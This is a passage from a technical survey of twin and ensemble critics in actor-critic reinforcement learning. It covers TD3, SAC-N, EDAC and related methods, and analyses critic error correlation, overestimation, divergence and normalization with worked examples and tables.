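The actor follows the slope of the critics' estimates, so similar slopes matter more directly for exploitation than similar hidden layers. An and colleagues measured these slopes in offline learning, using SAC with N critics that share the minimum as their target. For each pair of critics, they computed the cosine between the gradients with respect to the action, which is 1 when both estimates rise fastest in the same direction. They then took the lowest cosine of any pair. On a dataset of mediocre runs by the one-legged Hopper robot, returns were much worse when even this lowest cosine was high.

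The comparison is confounded because alignment was varied by changing N, the number of critics. Two critics form one pair, while the 500 needed for this dataset form 124,750. The lowest pairwise cosine would therefore fall as N grows, even if a typical pair stayed equally aligned. A larger ensemble also has a lower minimum value estimate, which could improve returns by itself.

An and colleagues do give a mathematical reason to expect aligned slopes to cause trouble. Their Proposition 1 makes three assumptions: all N critics agree on the value of a recorded action, each estimate is linear near that action, and every gradient has length 1. If the lowest cosine is 1 − ε, then there is a direction in which a step of length k leaves the estimates with a variance of at most

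k² ε (N − 1)/(N d),

where d is the number of action dimensions. If ε is small, the critics barely disagree along that direction, and the minimum hardly penalizes moving that way.

The proof adds up the variance of the gradients over all d dimensions, which gives 1 minus the squared length of the average gradient. If the gradients nearly agree, their average has a length close to 1, and the total variance is at most ε(N − 1)/N. The variance in the direction where it is smallest can't exceed the average over all directions, which is the total divided by d.

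For example, suppose a robot has two motors, and both critics value a recorded action at 100. The table shows what happens when the actor adds 10 units of torque to one motor or the other.

| | Slopes nearly agree (cosine 0.84) | Slopes nearly opposite (cosine −0.84) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of Q₁ for motors 1 and 2 | 0.96, 0.28 | 0.28, 0.96 |
| Slope of Q₂ for motors 1 and 2 | 0.96, −0.28 | 0.28, −0.96 |
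| Estimates with more torque on motor 1 | 109.6 and 109.6 | 102.8 and 102.8 |
| Estimates with more torque on motor 2 | 102.8 and 97.2 | 109.6 and 90.4 |

Suppose the extra torque on motor 1 has no real benefit. When the slopes nearly agree, both critics overestimate its benefit by the same 9.6, so taking the minimum subtracts nothing. When the slopes are nearly opposite, the critics still agree about motor 1, but they overestimate the benefit by only 2.8.

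The example also shows something the proposition leaves out, which is that with at least two action dimensions, two critics always have a direction along which they don't disagree, however different their slopes are. As long as both estimates are linear, any step perpendicular to the difference between their gradients changes them equally. If the gradients have the same length and aren't exactly opposite, both estimates rise along one such direction. Less alignment makes that rise slower but doesn't prevent it. With d action dimensions, it takes at least d + 1 critics to rule out every direction in which all estimates change equally, or 22 for the humanoid with 21 action dimensions.

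Real gradients also differ in length, which the cosine ignores. If two critics' estimates start equal and rise in the same direction by 1 and 2 per unit of torque, the cosine is 1, but the estimates are 10 apart after 10 units. Gradients may also align because both critics are right about which direction is better.

### Gaps between the estimates

Disagreement is the easiest quantity to record because it only requires subtracting one estimate from the other. An and colleagues measured disagreement among ten critics on a dataset from the HalfCheetah robot. Throughout training, the minimum was further below the average for random actions than for recorded ones, so it penalized unfamiliar actions more. However, an actor that searches for a high minimum favors the unfamiliar actions on which the critics agree, rather than picking among them at random.

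Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the gap between twin critics resembles the gap between critics from separate training runs by measuring how the early twin gap correlates with the differences between runs. They present the result as evidence that the twin gap can stand in for variation between runs. But such a correlation only shows that the two gaps rise and fall together. It could appear even if twins disagreed a tenth as much as separate runs on every task. An error that every run makes would not show up in either gap.

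Two other papers report large gaps between the critics. In *GRAC*, Shao, You and colleagues (2020) trained a variant of their algorithm with clipped double Q-learning on the four-legged Ant. At the next actions used in the targets, Q₁ was always above Q₂, and it eventually grew so much faster that learning diverged. Shao and colleagues attribute this to training the actor to maximize only Q₁, which makes it favor actions that Q₁ overrates relative to Q₂. TD3 trains its actor the same way, but the tested variant had no slowly updated target networks, and an additional search steered its actor towards actions with a high Q₁. The effect may therefore be weaker in TD3.

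Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, report large gaps between SAC's two critics when a second learner, the adversary, disturbs the robot to lower its reward. They measured the gap as the average absolute difference between the critics' estimates over each batch. They attribute the large gaps to the adversary, but both methods in their plot train with one, so the plot doesn't isolate the adversary's effect.

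Critics whose estimates differ widely can still share a large error. If each critic's error is the sum of a shared part with a standard deviation of 60 and a separate part with a standard deviation of 20, all independent and Gaussian, the estimates differ by 23 on average, yet ρ is 0.9. A persistent gap like the one on Ant can also occur while both critics overestimate. In the earlier Gaussian model with ρ = 0.5, if an actor finds an action for which Q₁ is 3.72σ too high, Q₂ is on average 1.86σ too high. The critics then differ by nearly 2σ, and the minimum is still far above the true value.

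### Measuring the errors directly

In a simulator, it is possible to estimate the true value of an action by trying it:

1. Pause training and freeze the actor and both critics.
2. Pick a state from the replay buffer and an action to test.
3. Reset the simulator to that state, take the action, let the actor choose every later action, and add up the discounted rewards. Repeat this "rollout" several times and average the returns.
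4. Subtract the average return from Q₁ and from Q₂ to get the two critics' measured errors.
5. Repeat for many states and actions, then correlate the two lists of errors.

The returns must measure the same quantity the critics estimate. SAC's critics include the reward for random behavior in later steps, so the rollouts must include it too. TD3's critics learn from slightly noisy next actions, and a rollout without that noise may have a different value. Stopping a rollout too early leaves out later rewards. At γ = 0.99, a cutoff after 500 steps misses about 0.7% of the return if the reward is constant. Any such mismatch affects both critics' measured errors and can look like a shared error.

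Results for buffer actions should be separate from results for the actor's own actions. The critics have trained on the buffer actions, so their errors there may be small and mostly unrelated. The learning targets instead use the actor's actions, which the actor chose for their high estimates. Testing several actions in each state also helps, because a correlation over all states can hide the differences between actions that affect the actor's choice.

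The correlation should be reported with each critic's average error and the percentage of cases in which both overestimate, because a shared constant bias doesn't affect the correlation. If both critics are about 40 too high on every action the actor chooses, that percentage is 100% even when the correlation is zero. For Gaussian errors that average zero, it would be 25% at ρ = 0, 33% at ρ = 0.5 and 43% at ρ = 0.9. Correlation alone can't raise it above 50% in this model, so a higher percentage means that at least one critic overestimates on average.

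### Keeping rollout noise out of the correlation

If the actor or the environment is random, the average return is a noisy reference, which makes the critics' errors look more correlated than they are. If the true errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ, and the noise is independent of them with variance τ², the measured correlation is

(ρσ² + τ²)/(σ² + τ²).

With σ² = τ² = 1, unrelated errors appear to have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging n rollouts divides the noise variance by n, so four times as many rollouts reduce the false correlation to 0.2. But returns can vary far more than the critics' errors. If the noise in a single return has ten times the standard deviation of the errors, it takes about 1,900 rollouts per action to reduce the false correlation to 0.05.

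Two independent sets of rollouts, one for each critic, keep the noise out of the covariance more cheaply, as Afrin and Shihab showed for language-model evaluators. Let G_A and G_B be the average returns of the two sets for the same state and action. The noise still inflates the variances of Q₁ − G_A and Q₂ − G_B, so an ordinary correlation between these two lists would be too low. The same trick corrects the variances, because the covariance between Q₁ − G_A and Q₁ − G_B is the variance of the first critic's true error. The corrected estimate is

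ρ = Cov(Q₁ − G_A, Q₂ − G_B) / √(Cov(Q₁ − G_A, Q₁ − G_B) · Cov(Q₂ − G_A, Q₂ − G_B)).

The next table shows what each method would give in a very large sample when the errors have the same variance as the noise in each average return.

| True ρ | One set of rollouts | Two sets, uncorrected variances | Two sets, corrected variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
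| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

In a small sample, the corrected estimate can be erratic and even exceed 1. Using two sets doesn't remove errors common to both, such as those from stopping rollouts too early. It also doesn't correct the count of joint overestimates, which still requires averages with little noise. With TD3, this noise may not arise. Its actor is deterministic without exploration noise, and so are many simulated robot tasks once the starting state is fixed. When both are deterministic, a single rollout gives the exact return.

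### What researchers have measured so far

Most parts of this procedure are already in use. *SARC* (2023) saves SAC's actor and critic every 10,000 steps and compares the critic's estimate for the first action of an episode with the return from rollouts. It reports squared differences, which don't show whether the estimates were too high or too low. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) compares TD3's estimates with true values on six control tasks. *Gauging, Measuring, and Controlling Critic Complexity in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) logs the critic's bias, including its sign, at checkpoints during TD3 training. Rollouts take most of the computation in such a study, so recording both critics' errors for each action would add very little.

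Three arXiv searches found no measured error correlation for TD3 or SAC critics. They covered the error correlation of these critics, correlated errors caused by a shared buffer and target, and the Pearson correlation between two critics' estimates. Only arXiv was searched, so a figure may exist elsewhere. Saglam and colleagues call the correlation in TD3 "moderate", but they infer this from TD3's delayed actor updates. Without a measured value, it is unclear whether real twin critics are closer to ρ = 0.5, where the minimum still subtracts 71% as much as with independent errors, or to ρ = 0.99, where it subtracts only 10% as much.

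## Measured overestimation and underestimation when the minimum is in use

Even without a value for ρ, the average error of the minimum can show that both critics overestimate. The minimum is never above either critic's estimate, so if the minimum is 50 too high on average over a set of states, each critic is at least 50 too high on average over that set. A negative average is less informative, because it can come from one very low critic or from many underestimates that outweigh a few large overestimates.

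In ordinary online learning, measured value estimates are usually below the true value on average. In offline learning, and in some online systems that perform many training updates per new environment step, both critics can overestimate by factors of thousands.

### TD3 in online learning

Fujimoto and colleagues tracked the bias on Hopper and Walker2d over a million steps. They compared the average value estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes that followed the current policy from states in the replay buffer. DDPG, the single-critic algorithm that TD3 builds on, clearly overestimated. Taking the minimum of two critics greatly reduced the overestimation.

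Saglam and colleagues later measured a retuned TD3 on a wider set of tasks. It overestimated briefly at the start and underestimated for the rest of training. The underestimate eventually leveled off on a two-legged walking task and a lunar landing task, but it kept growing on the other tasks. One would expect this pattern if small deductions add up from state to state, as in the toy chain.

Saglam and colleagues argue instead that exploration exposes the system to more varied rewards, which increases the variance of the estimates and therefore the amount the minimum subtracts. But the minimum subtracts half the difference between the critics' estimates, so more varied rewards would increase that amount only if they made the critics' errors differ more. The measurements don't distinguish between the two explanations.

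The bias measurement also has a small mismatch. The estimates came from 1,000 sampled state-action pairs, while the returns came from letting the current policy choose every action. If some of the sampled actions came from older, worse policies, even a perfect critic would seem to underestimate. But a single worse action usually lowers an episode's return only slightly, so this probably doesn't explain a gap that keeps growing. The estimates also came from the first critic alone. If that critic is too low on average, the minimum of the two must be at least as low.

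In He and Hou's rule, a weight of 1 gives the ordinary minimum. The weights that work best are often lower, which also suggests that the minimum subtracts too much. Saglam and colleagues took some weights from the original paper and tuned others themselves, and their values include 0.30 for Humanoid, 0.50 for Hopper and 0.75 for Ant. This evidence is indirect because the weights were tuned for high returns rather than accurate estimates.

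### Removing or replacing the minimum

If the minimum usually underestimates, a less pessimistic rule might do better. The results depend on the task and on the rest of the system.

Fujimoto and colleagues found that removing the minimum from TD3 lowered returns on three of four tasks. They also tried adding only the minimum to their retuned version of DDPG. The average return rose from 564 to 3,819 on Ant and from 2,362 to 3,979 on Walker2d, hardly changed on Hopper, and fell from 8,401 to 6,470 on HalfCheetah.

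Two papers from 2025 also support taking the minimum. One of them, *D2 Actor Critic* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025), uses critics that predict a probability distribution over returns instead of a single number. The target uses the whole distribution from whichever critic has the lower average. Removing this rule clearly reduced performance on three simulated walking tasks, and performance fell furthest when the critics also went back to predicting a single number.

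In *ADDQ*, Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025) tested a more flexible rule in which each critic's target mixes its own estimate with the other critic's, in proportions that depend on the spread of the predicted returns. On five simulated robot tasks, this did better than a single critic or ordinary Double Q-learning, but Döring and colleagues describe it as "not competitive with clipping". A weighted average of two estimates is never lower than their minimum, so the minimum's extra pessimism seems to have helped on these tasks. Neither paper reports the size of the bias in these robot tasks, so the higher scores don't show how much shared overestimation remained.

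Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, found the opposite for SAC with very small actors. They shrank the actor's two hidden layers from the standard 256 units each to as few as 8, which left about 1% of its weights, and kept the critics at full size. Returns fell, and so did the critics' estimates. Replacing the minimum with the average or even the maximum of the two critics recovered much of the lost return. On one hopping task, a small actor trained this way sometimes beat the full-size actor trained with the minimum. The average also helped when they hid two thirds of the inputs from the actor.

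Mastikhina and colleagues attribute the small actors' worse performance to underestimation, which they say leads to poor exploration and therefore poor data. Their measurements support the claim about poor data better than the claim about underestimation. A full-size actor did worse when trained on data that a small actor had collected, and the smallest actor generally improved with data from a full-size one. But they compared the small actors' value estimates with those of the full-size system, not with actual returns. A worse policy has lower true values, so its critics should give lower estimates even if they are accurate.

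The maximum succeeded even though it makes overestimation worse wherever the critics disagree, since it equals the average of the two estimates plus half their difference. If these actors had been badly exploiting the critics' errors, the maximum should have lowered their returns. One possible reason it didn't is that a network with so few units can't fit its actions closely to the errors in each state. Another is that online learning lets the system try overrated actions and correct its estimates.

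### In offline learning, all the critics can overestimate

With a fixed dataset, there is no such correction. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) provides the clearest measurements, comparing predicted values with actual returns on three Hopper datasets. The predicted value is the critics' estimate of the trained policy's return, averaged over states in the dataset. For the ensembles, it uses the minimum of 2, 4, 10 or 20 critics.

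| Dataset | 2 critics | 4 critics | 10 critics | 20 critics | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | +3.7 million | +2.9 million | +320,000 | +24,050 | −43 |
| Mixed | +15 million | +59,930 | +8,920 | +2,470 | −11 |
| Medium | +26 trillion | +438 million | +1.1 trillion | +885,000 | −7 |

For comparison, the best TD3 policies on Hopper earn a reward of about 3.6 per step, which is a discounted return of about 360 with γ = 0.99. Even the smallest ensemble error in the table is nearly seven times as large as that return.

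These are the errors of the minimum, so every critic in each ensemble must have overestimated by at least this much on average. The estimates are also for actions that the trained policy favors. They are therefore direct evidence of the problem described in the earlier theory, where the actor ends up with actions whose values all of its critics greatly overestimate.

SAC also learns poor policies from such data. On a scale where random behavior scores about 0 and an expert about 100, SAC scored between 0.8 and 3.5 on these three datasets. Imitating the recorded actions scored 111.9 on medium-expert, 11.8 on mixed and 29.0 on medium. The SAC scores come from an earlier benchmark, so they may not come from the same training runs as the errors in the table.

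Larger ensembles usually had smaller errors, but on the medium dataset, ten critics had far larger errors than four. Differences this large are plausible if the estimates grow by a constant factor in each round of training. After 2,000 rounds, growth of 1% per round multiplies a value by about 440 million, while growth of 0.5% multiplies it by about 21,000. Small differences in growth rate, or in when growth begins, can therefore change the final error by orders of magnitude.

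Conservative Q-learning avoids the problem by adding a term to the critics' training that lowers their estimates for actions the policy favors and raises them for recorded actions. BEAR, which keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, had errors of +66, +1,399 and +4 on the three datasets. Both methods address unfamiliar actions directly instead of relying on the critics' estimates to differ.

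### Why the minimum does not stop the growth

A small calculation shows how two critics can grow together while their disagreement stays the same. It is a new example, not a measurement.

Suppose the dataset contains a single transition with a reward of 1, and it doesn't contain the action that the policy would take next. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the estimates for the recorded action, and N₁ and N₂ the estimates for the missing next action. Each critic's distance from the shared target is

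δᵢ = 1 + γ min(N₁, N₂) − Qᵢ.

An update raises Qᵢ by αδᵢ. Because the network generalizes, the same update raises Nᵢ by kαδᵢ, even though there are no data for that action. If both critics start with the same Q, they have the same δ and receive identical updates, so N₁ − N₂ never changes. Each update multiplies δ by

1 + α(γk − 1).

If γk is below 1, δ shrinks and the estimates settle, but if it is above 1, the estimates grow without limit. The theorem by Ghasemipour and colleagues assumes that the second case does not occur.

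The next table uses α = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and k = 1.2. Both critics start with Q = 0, and their values for the missing action differ by 4.

| Updates | N₁ | N₂ | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 100 | 39 | 35 | 4 |
| 200 | 262 | 258 | 4 |
| 500 | about 70,700 | about 70,700 | 4 |

If no reward can exceed 1, no true value can exceed 100. With a target based on N₁ alone, the first δ would be 4.96 instead of 1, but the growth rate would be the same. Taking the minimum therefore delays the growth by about 86 updates but doesn't stop it. If N₂ had started low enough to make δ negative, both critics would have fallen without limit instead.

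The estimates of real critics don't have to grow by a constant factor at each update. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of offline learning by Yue and colleagues (2023) that predicts from the network's kernel whether the estimates will diverge. For networks with several layers trained with the common Adam optimizer, the analysis predicts that the estimates grow as a power of the number of updates, which is slower than exponential growth. Bu and colleagues observed this kind of slowing in their own online experiments, where the logarithm of the estimates curved downward in all 72 diverging runs they checked.

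### Divergence when online systems update very often

An online system can behave like an offline one for a while if it trains many times on each new step. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case of this. They collected 1,000 random transitions in a task where a robotic finger spins an object, then trained SAC on them for up to 100,000 updates before collecting anything new.

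The estimates started at a reasonable level and then grew enormously, even for the recorded actions. When normal training resumed, systems that had trained longer on the old data generally took longer to start learning. When Hussing and colleagues kept the actor close to the recorded actions during the first phase, the estimates still grew, but much less. This suggests that unfamiliar actions start much of the growth. Hussing and colleagues suspect that the optimizer's momentum, which carries earlier updates forward, then amplifies it.

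Similar growth occurred in ordinary training on a humanoid running task with 32 updates per step. It began at unpredictable times, not just early in training.

Hussing and colleagues conclude that the problem is more than statistical overestimation, mainly because taking the minimum of two critics was "insufficient" to prevent it. That argument is weak on its own, since the minimum also fails against statistical errors that both critics share. The critics' training losses are better evidence. They became very large, which shows that the critics were failing to fit their targets even on their training data.

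Bu and colleagues studied how often this happens. They trained SAC with wide critics (2,048 units per layer instead of the usual 256) and made four updates per step. They stopped any run in which the loss or the estimates exploded. On Walker2d, they stopped 31 of 64 runs within 80,000 steps, although the runs differed only in their random seeds. On Ant, they stopped 11 of 32. Most of the remaining Walker2d runs still had growing estimates at the end.

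They recorded only the first critic's estimates, but their numbers suggest that both critics diverged. When a run stopped, the first critic's estimates were around 100,000 in size. The stopping rule had allowed a squared error of up to 100 million, or a typical gap of about 10,000 between estimate and target, so just before the stop the targets must also have been close to 100,000 in size. If the estimates grew upward, as they did in the experiments by Hussing and colleagues, the slowly updated copies of both critics must have been that high, because the targets use the minimum of the two.

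Frequent updates don't always cause divergence. With standard networks and smaller batches, none of 24 Walker2d runs diverged in 40,000 steps, even at 16 updates per step, whereas all ten runs with the wide networks diverged. On HalfCheetah, no run triggered the stopping rule, even with the wide critics.

### How normalization limits the growth

A critic's last layer computes its estimate as a weighted sum of features, which are the outputs of the layer before. Hussing and colleagues divide the list of features by its length, so that it always has length 1:

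f(x) = x / ‖x‖.

The last layer's weights then have to account for the size of the estimates. With this change, the estimates no longer diverged during the 100,000 updates on old data and settled at about the right scale. The system began to learn as soon as it received new data. On a benchmark of simulated control tasks, it did much better than the unmodified network at both 8 and 32 updates per step. At 8, it roughly matched a system that made 32 updates per step and periodically reset its networks.

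The toy example suggests one reason why this works. Suppose only the last layer learns. A step that raises the estimate for the recorded action by 1 then raises the estimate for the missing action by

k = f · f′ / (f · f),

where f and f′ are the two lists of features. If f′ points in the same direction as f but is 1.2 times as long, k is 1.2 and the estimates explode. If both have length 1, k can't exceed 1, so γk stays below 1 and the estimates settle. This is not a general proof, because real critics train on many transitions at once and their earlier layers learn too. But it shows how normalization can prevent growth that the minimum can't, without making the critics disagree more.

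Bu and colleagues tested a more common method, layer normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard average and spread. They trained 32 pairs of Walker2d runs. The two runs in each pair shared a seed, but only one used normalized critics. The plain critics diverged in 17 of their 32 runs and the normalized critics in none. Both versions had twin critics, so the difference came from the normalization.

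In the 15 pairs where neither run diverged, however, the median return near the end was lower with normalization (85) than without it (252). These runs lasted only 80,000 steps, so normalization may have slowed early learning without limiting the final result. In experiments with their smallest actors, Mastikhina and colleagues also tried layer normalization and several other ways of regularizing the critics. Many of these raised the value estimates but did little to improve the returns.

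Normalization limits how far an update on one action can push up the estimates for others, but it doesn't stop an actor from choosing actions that both critics moderately overrate. The minimum helps with that if the critics disagree, and a system can use both methods. Bu and colleagues changed the normalization but kept the twin critics, while Mastikhina and colleagues tested normalization and the average separately. Neither experiment shows whether a large normalized critic still benefits from the minimum.

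Zhang and colleagues keep the minimum and point out that TD-MPC2, a leading method that plans with a learned model, also uses it in the part that learns without planning. Mastikhina and colleagues recommend the average or the maximum when the actor is small. BRO and SimBa, two recent designs for large critics, include layer normalization.

### Why new experience makes such a difference

The online and offline results differ because new experience can correct errors that both critics share, while a fixed dataset can't. In the toy example, if the system tries the missing action and the episode ends with a reward of 0, the buffer then contains a target of 0 for that action that doesn't depend on either critic. If training alternates between the two transitions from the start, and both estimates depend on the same feature, the estimates for the bad action never rise above 5. Without the second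 transition, they reach 70,700. Online, the minimum therefore only has to limit the error until the system has tried the action.

How much a dataset can correct depends on which actions it covers. Che describes a standard measure of coverage, which divides how often a policy would take an action in a given state by how often that combination appears in the data. If the policy takes it 10% of the time and it makes up 0.1% of the data, the ratio is 100. If the data don't contain it, the ratio is infinite, and guarantees that require a finite ratio no longer apply. A dataset that covers the policy that collected it well may therefore give poor coverage of the policy the actor is moving towards.

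Two other experiments fit this account. Fujimoto and colleagues trained critics on Hopper with and without slowly updated target networks. When the policy was fixed, the estimates converged in both cases. When the actor kept learning from the critics, the estimates diverged if the target networks changed quickly. So an actor can find and amplify errors faster than the critics correct them, even as new experience arrives.

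In the other experiment, Mastikhina and colleagues gave the smallest actor data from a full-size one. Better data generally helped, but using it throughout training sometimes gave worse results than switching to the smallest actor's own data partway through. They suggest this may be the "tandem effect", in which a system learns poorly from another system's experience because it never tests its own mistakes.

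### What a negative average can hide

Online critics underestimate on average, but their actors may still be exploiting their errors. Suppose the minimum is 20 too low in 950 states and 60 too high in the other 50. The average error is −16, but in 5% of the states both critics overrate the actor's choice by at least 60. If these overestimates draw the policy towards those states, it may visit them much more often than their share of the buffer suggests.

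Reporting the highest error along with the average helps rule out overestimates that the average hides. *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (2022) reports both for Conservative Q-learning on three Hopper datasets. The estimates were 62, 143 and 80 too low on average, and the highest errors were −3, −29 and −5, so no sampled state had an estimate above the measured return.

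Even then, the actor can choose the wrong action, because its choice depends on the differences between the actions' estimated values. In the next example, both critics underestimate the values of both torques.

| Torque | True value | Q₁ | Q₂ | Minimum | Error of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 100 | 60 | 65 | 60 | −40 |
| Strong | 80 | 70 | 72 | 70 | −10 |

The actor picks the strong torque and gives up 20 in true value. Both critics overrate the strong torque relative to the gentle one, by 30 and 27. Measuring only the actor's chosen actions would give an average error of −10 and show no overestimation. Detecting this exploitation requires testing other actions in the same state, including ones the actor has learned to avoid.

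## Attempts to make critics more different, or more alike

If similar errors limit how well taking the minimum works, making the critics' errors less similar should help. Several researchers have tried this, while others report gains from making the critics more alike. None of the experiments below measured the error correlation before and after the change, so the evidence comes mostly from returns.

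### Two ways to lower the correlation

The error correlation can fall because the shared error shrinks or because the separate errors grow. The table gives new calculations comparing the two cases in the earlier Gaussian model, where the shared and separate errors are independent. The last column gives the level that the minimum's error exceeds on one action in a million.

| | Spread of shared error | Spread of separate errors | Error correlation ρ | Average reduction from the minimum | One-in-a-million error |
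|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 3 | 0.92 | 1.7 | 47 |
| Less shared error | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.7 | 16 |
| More separate error | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 5.6 | 55 |

Both changes lower ρ to 0.50, but only the first makes the critics more accurate. The second makes the minimum more pessimistic on average, but an actor that searches a million actions finds a larger error than before. For a long search over N actions, the error grows as σ√((1 + ρ) log N), and σ²(1 + ρ) equals twice the variance of the shared error plus the variance of each critic's separate error. Adding separate error to every action therefore increases the largest error that a long search finds. Separate error can still help if most of it falls on the actions that the critics overrate.

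A penalty on similarity between the critics can easily add separate error to each one, but it cannot directly reduce the error they share because it doesn't use the true values.

### Penalizing similar features

In Decorrelated Double Q-learning, Chen adds a penalty to the critics' training loss. For each state and action, the penalty is twice the squared cosine between the outputs of the two critics' last hidden layers.

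Critics with different features can still make the same errors. Suppose the last hidden layer has two neurons. In the first critic they output 3 and 1, with weights of 10 and 20, so the estimate is 3 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 50. The second critic is identical except that its two neurons have swapped places. They output 1 and 3, with weights of 20 and 10, so the estimate is still 50. The cosine similarity between the two critics' features, (3, 1) and (1, 3), is only 0.6. Rearranging neurons can therefore lower the similarity penalty without changing any estimate.

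Chen compared the method with TD3 over five trials of a million steps. The table lists the highest average return for four simulated robots, with the standard deviation over trials.

| Task | TD3 | Decorrelated Double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,373 ± 1,000 | 5,265 ± 633 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,637 ± 859 | 9,958 ± 936 |
| Hopper | 3,224 ± 514 | 3,364 ± 584 |
| Walker2d | 4,583 ± 526 | 4,129 ± 271 |

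The gain on Ant and the loss on Walker2d are each about 1.7 times their standard error, so the evidence for a benefit on Ant is about as strong as the evidence for harm on Walker2d. The differences on HalfCheetah and Hopper are well within the variation between trials.

The method also makes a second change, which the experiments don't separate from the penalty. It replaces Q₁ with

Q₁ − β(Q₂ − Q̄₂),

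where Q̄₂ is the estimate from the slowly updated copy of the second critic. This is a control variate, a correction meant to cancel noise that two estimates have in common. Chen sets β to the same cosine that the penalty pushes towards zero. The better the penalty works, the smaller the correction becomes, which makes it even harder to tell which change affected the returns.

### Making the weights unequal

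Sheikh and Bölöni tried to keep critics different by rewarding the networks for having unequal norms, where a network's norm is a single number for the overall size of its weights. Four of their five measures of inequality come from economics, including the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. For two networks, the Gini coefficient is zero if their norms are equal and 0.25 if their norms are 10 and 30.

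The experiments used three small games and two methods that have no actor: Maxmin DQN, which uses the lowest estimate for each action, and Ensemble DQN, which uses the average. On Catcher, the best modified version of Maxmin DQN reached the top score and stayed there after two million steps, while the original peaked at about 3.5 million steps and then declined. On PixelCopter, the best modified versions earned at least twice the return of the other methods, and on Asterix at least 50% more, although they learned more slowly at first.

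These comparisons show only the best of the five measures for each game and algorithm, and Sheikh and Bölöni also picked the reward strength that worked best. But selection alone probably doesn't explain the gains. All five measures beat the unmodified algorithms on every game, with ensembles of two, three and four networks, and most of the differences were statistically significant.

It is less clear that smaller shared errors caused the improvement. A network's norm can change without changing any of its estimates. For example, in a network with the common ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights leaves the output the same. The similarity of the networks' outputs did fall, but only from more than 96% to about 90% on the CKA measure described earlier.

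Ensemble DQN also improved, so the benefit isn't specific to taking the minimum. Less correlated errors would help an average too, because they partly cancel. But the reward for unequal norms could also have changed how quickly the networks learned.

### Taking the minimum of many critics

A simpler way to get more disagreement is to train more critics. An and colleagues did this for offline learning with SAC-N, a version of SAC that uses the minimum of N critics in both the learning target and the actor's objective. If the N estimates for an action are independent draws from a Gaussian with average m and standard deviation σ, their minimum averages approximately

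m − σ Φ⁻¹((N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1)),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations. For two critics the formula subtracts 0.60σ, slightly more than the exact 0.56σ. It is more accurate for larger ensembles.

The average m is the true value plus the shared error, and it doesn't depend on N. Adding critics only increases the multiple of σ that the minimum subtracts. The next table shows how large a shared overestimate this subtraction can offset on average when σ is 5.

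| Number of critics | Standard deviations subtracted | Shared overestimate offset |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 7.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.3 |
| 500 | 3.03 | 15.2 |

Going from 50 critics to 500 increases the offset by only about 4, and offsetting a shared overestimate of 50 would take roughly 10²³ critics. The offset also doesn't depend on the shared error, so an action with the same σ and no shared error gets the same deduction, and its value ends up too low.

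A large ensemble can still be useful if its critics disagree more about the actions they overrate. An and colleagues found that taking the minimum penalized random actions more than recorded ones, and that this gap grew with the number of critics, N. Across 18 locomotion datasets, ordinary SAC with two critics averaged a normalized score of 16.2, SAC-N averaged 84.5, and conservative Q-learning averaged 73.7 in their reproduction. On a dataset of mediocre Hopper runs, SAC scored 0.8 and SAC-N 100.3.

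That dataset needed 500 critics, but others needed far fewer, and five were enough on the datasets taken from replay buffers. The critics' disagreement contained useful information in these tasks, but on some datasets the system needed a very large multiple of that disagreement.

### More critics in online learning

Larger ensembles under the minimum have not brought the same gain online. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues, 2020) varied the number of critics in SAC on standard robot tasks. No number improved on the published results, with either standard-sized or larger critics. This fits the earlier measurements, in which online critics usually underestimated already, since adding critics makes underestimation worse.

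In their own method, Truncated Quantile Critics (TQC), each critic predicts 25 possible returns instead of one average. To control pessimism, TQC pools the predictions of all the critics, drops the highest few, and uses the rest as the target. Dropping two predictions per critic worked best on three of the five tasks. Hopper did best with five dropped and HalfCheetah with none. The HalfCheetah result agrees with the small gain on that task when Fujimoto and colleagues removed the minimum from TD3.

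TQC can reduce overestimation even with one critic, because it uses the spread of the predicted returns rather than disagreement between critics. On the Humanoid task, TQC with a single critic beat the best earlier method. Adding critics still improved returns, up to about three. The right amount of pessimism is therefore partly separate from the benefit of having several critics, whereas adding critics to a minimum changes both. Like taking the minimum, truncation doesn't remove an error that all the critics share.

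REDQ (Randomized Ensembled Double Q-learning), a 2021 algorithm, trains ten critics, but each target uses the minimum of only two, picked at random. If the critics' separate errors are independent and Gaussian, the average deduction is therefore the same as for twin critics, 0.56 times the standard deviation of those errors. Over many updates, the targets average over different pairs, which reduces some of the separate error but none of the shared error.

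### Pushing the slopes apart

An and colleagues designed their second method, EDAC (Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic), to need fewer critics. It penalizes critics whose estimates rise in the same direction at a recorded action. For every pair of critics, it adds the cosine between their slopes, multiplied by a strength η, to the training loss. With η = 0, EDAC is the same as SAC-N.

The critics still have to fit the targets at recorded actions, so their estimates stay close there. If their slopes differ, the estimates diverge as the actor's choices move away from those actions. With straight-line estimates, the disagreement grows in proportion to the distance. The penalty therefore makes the critics' errors differ mainly on unfamiliar actions, where this matters most for offline learning.

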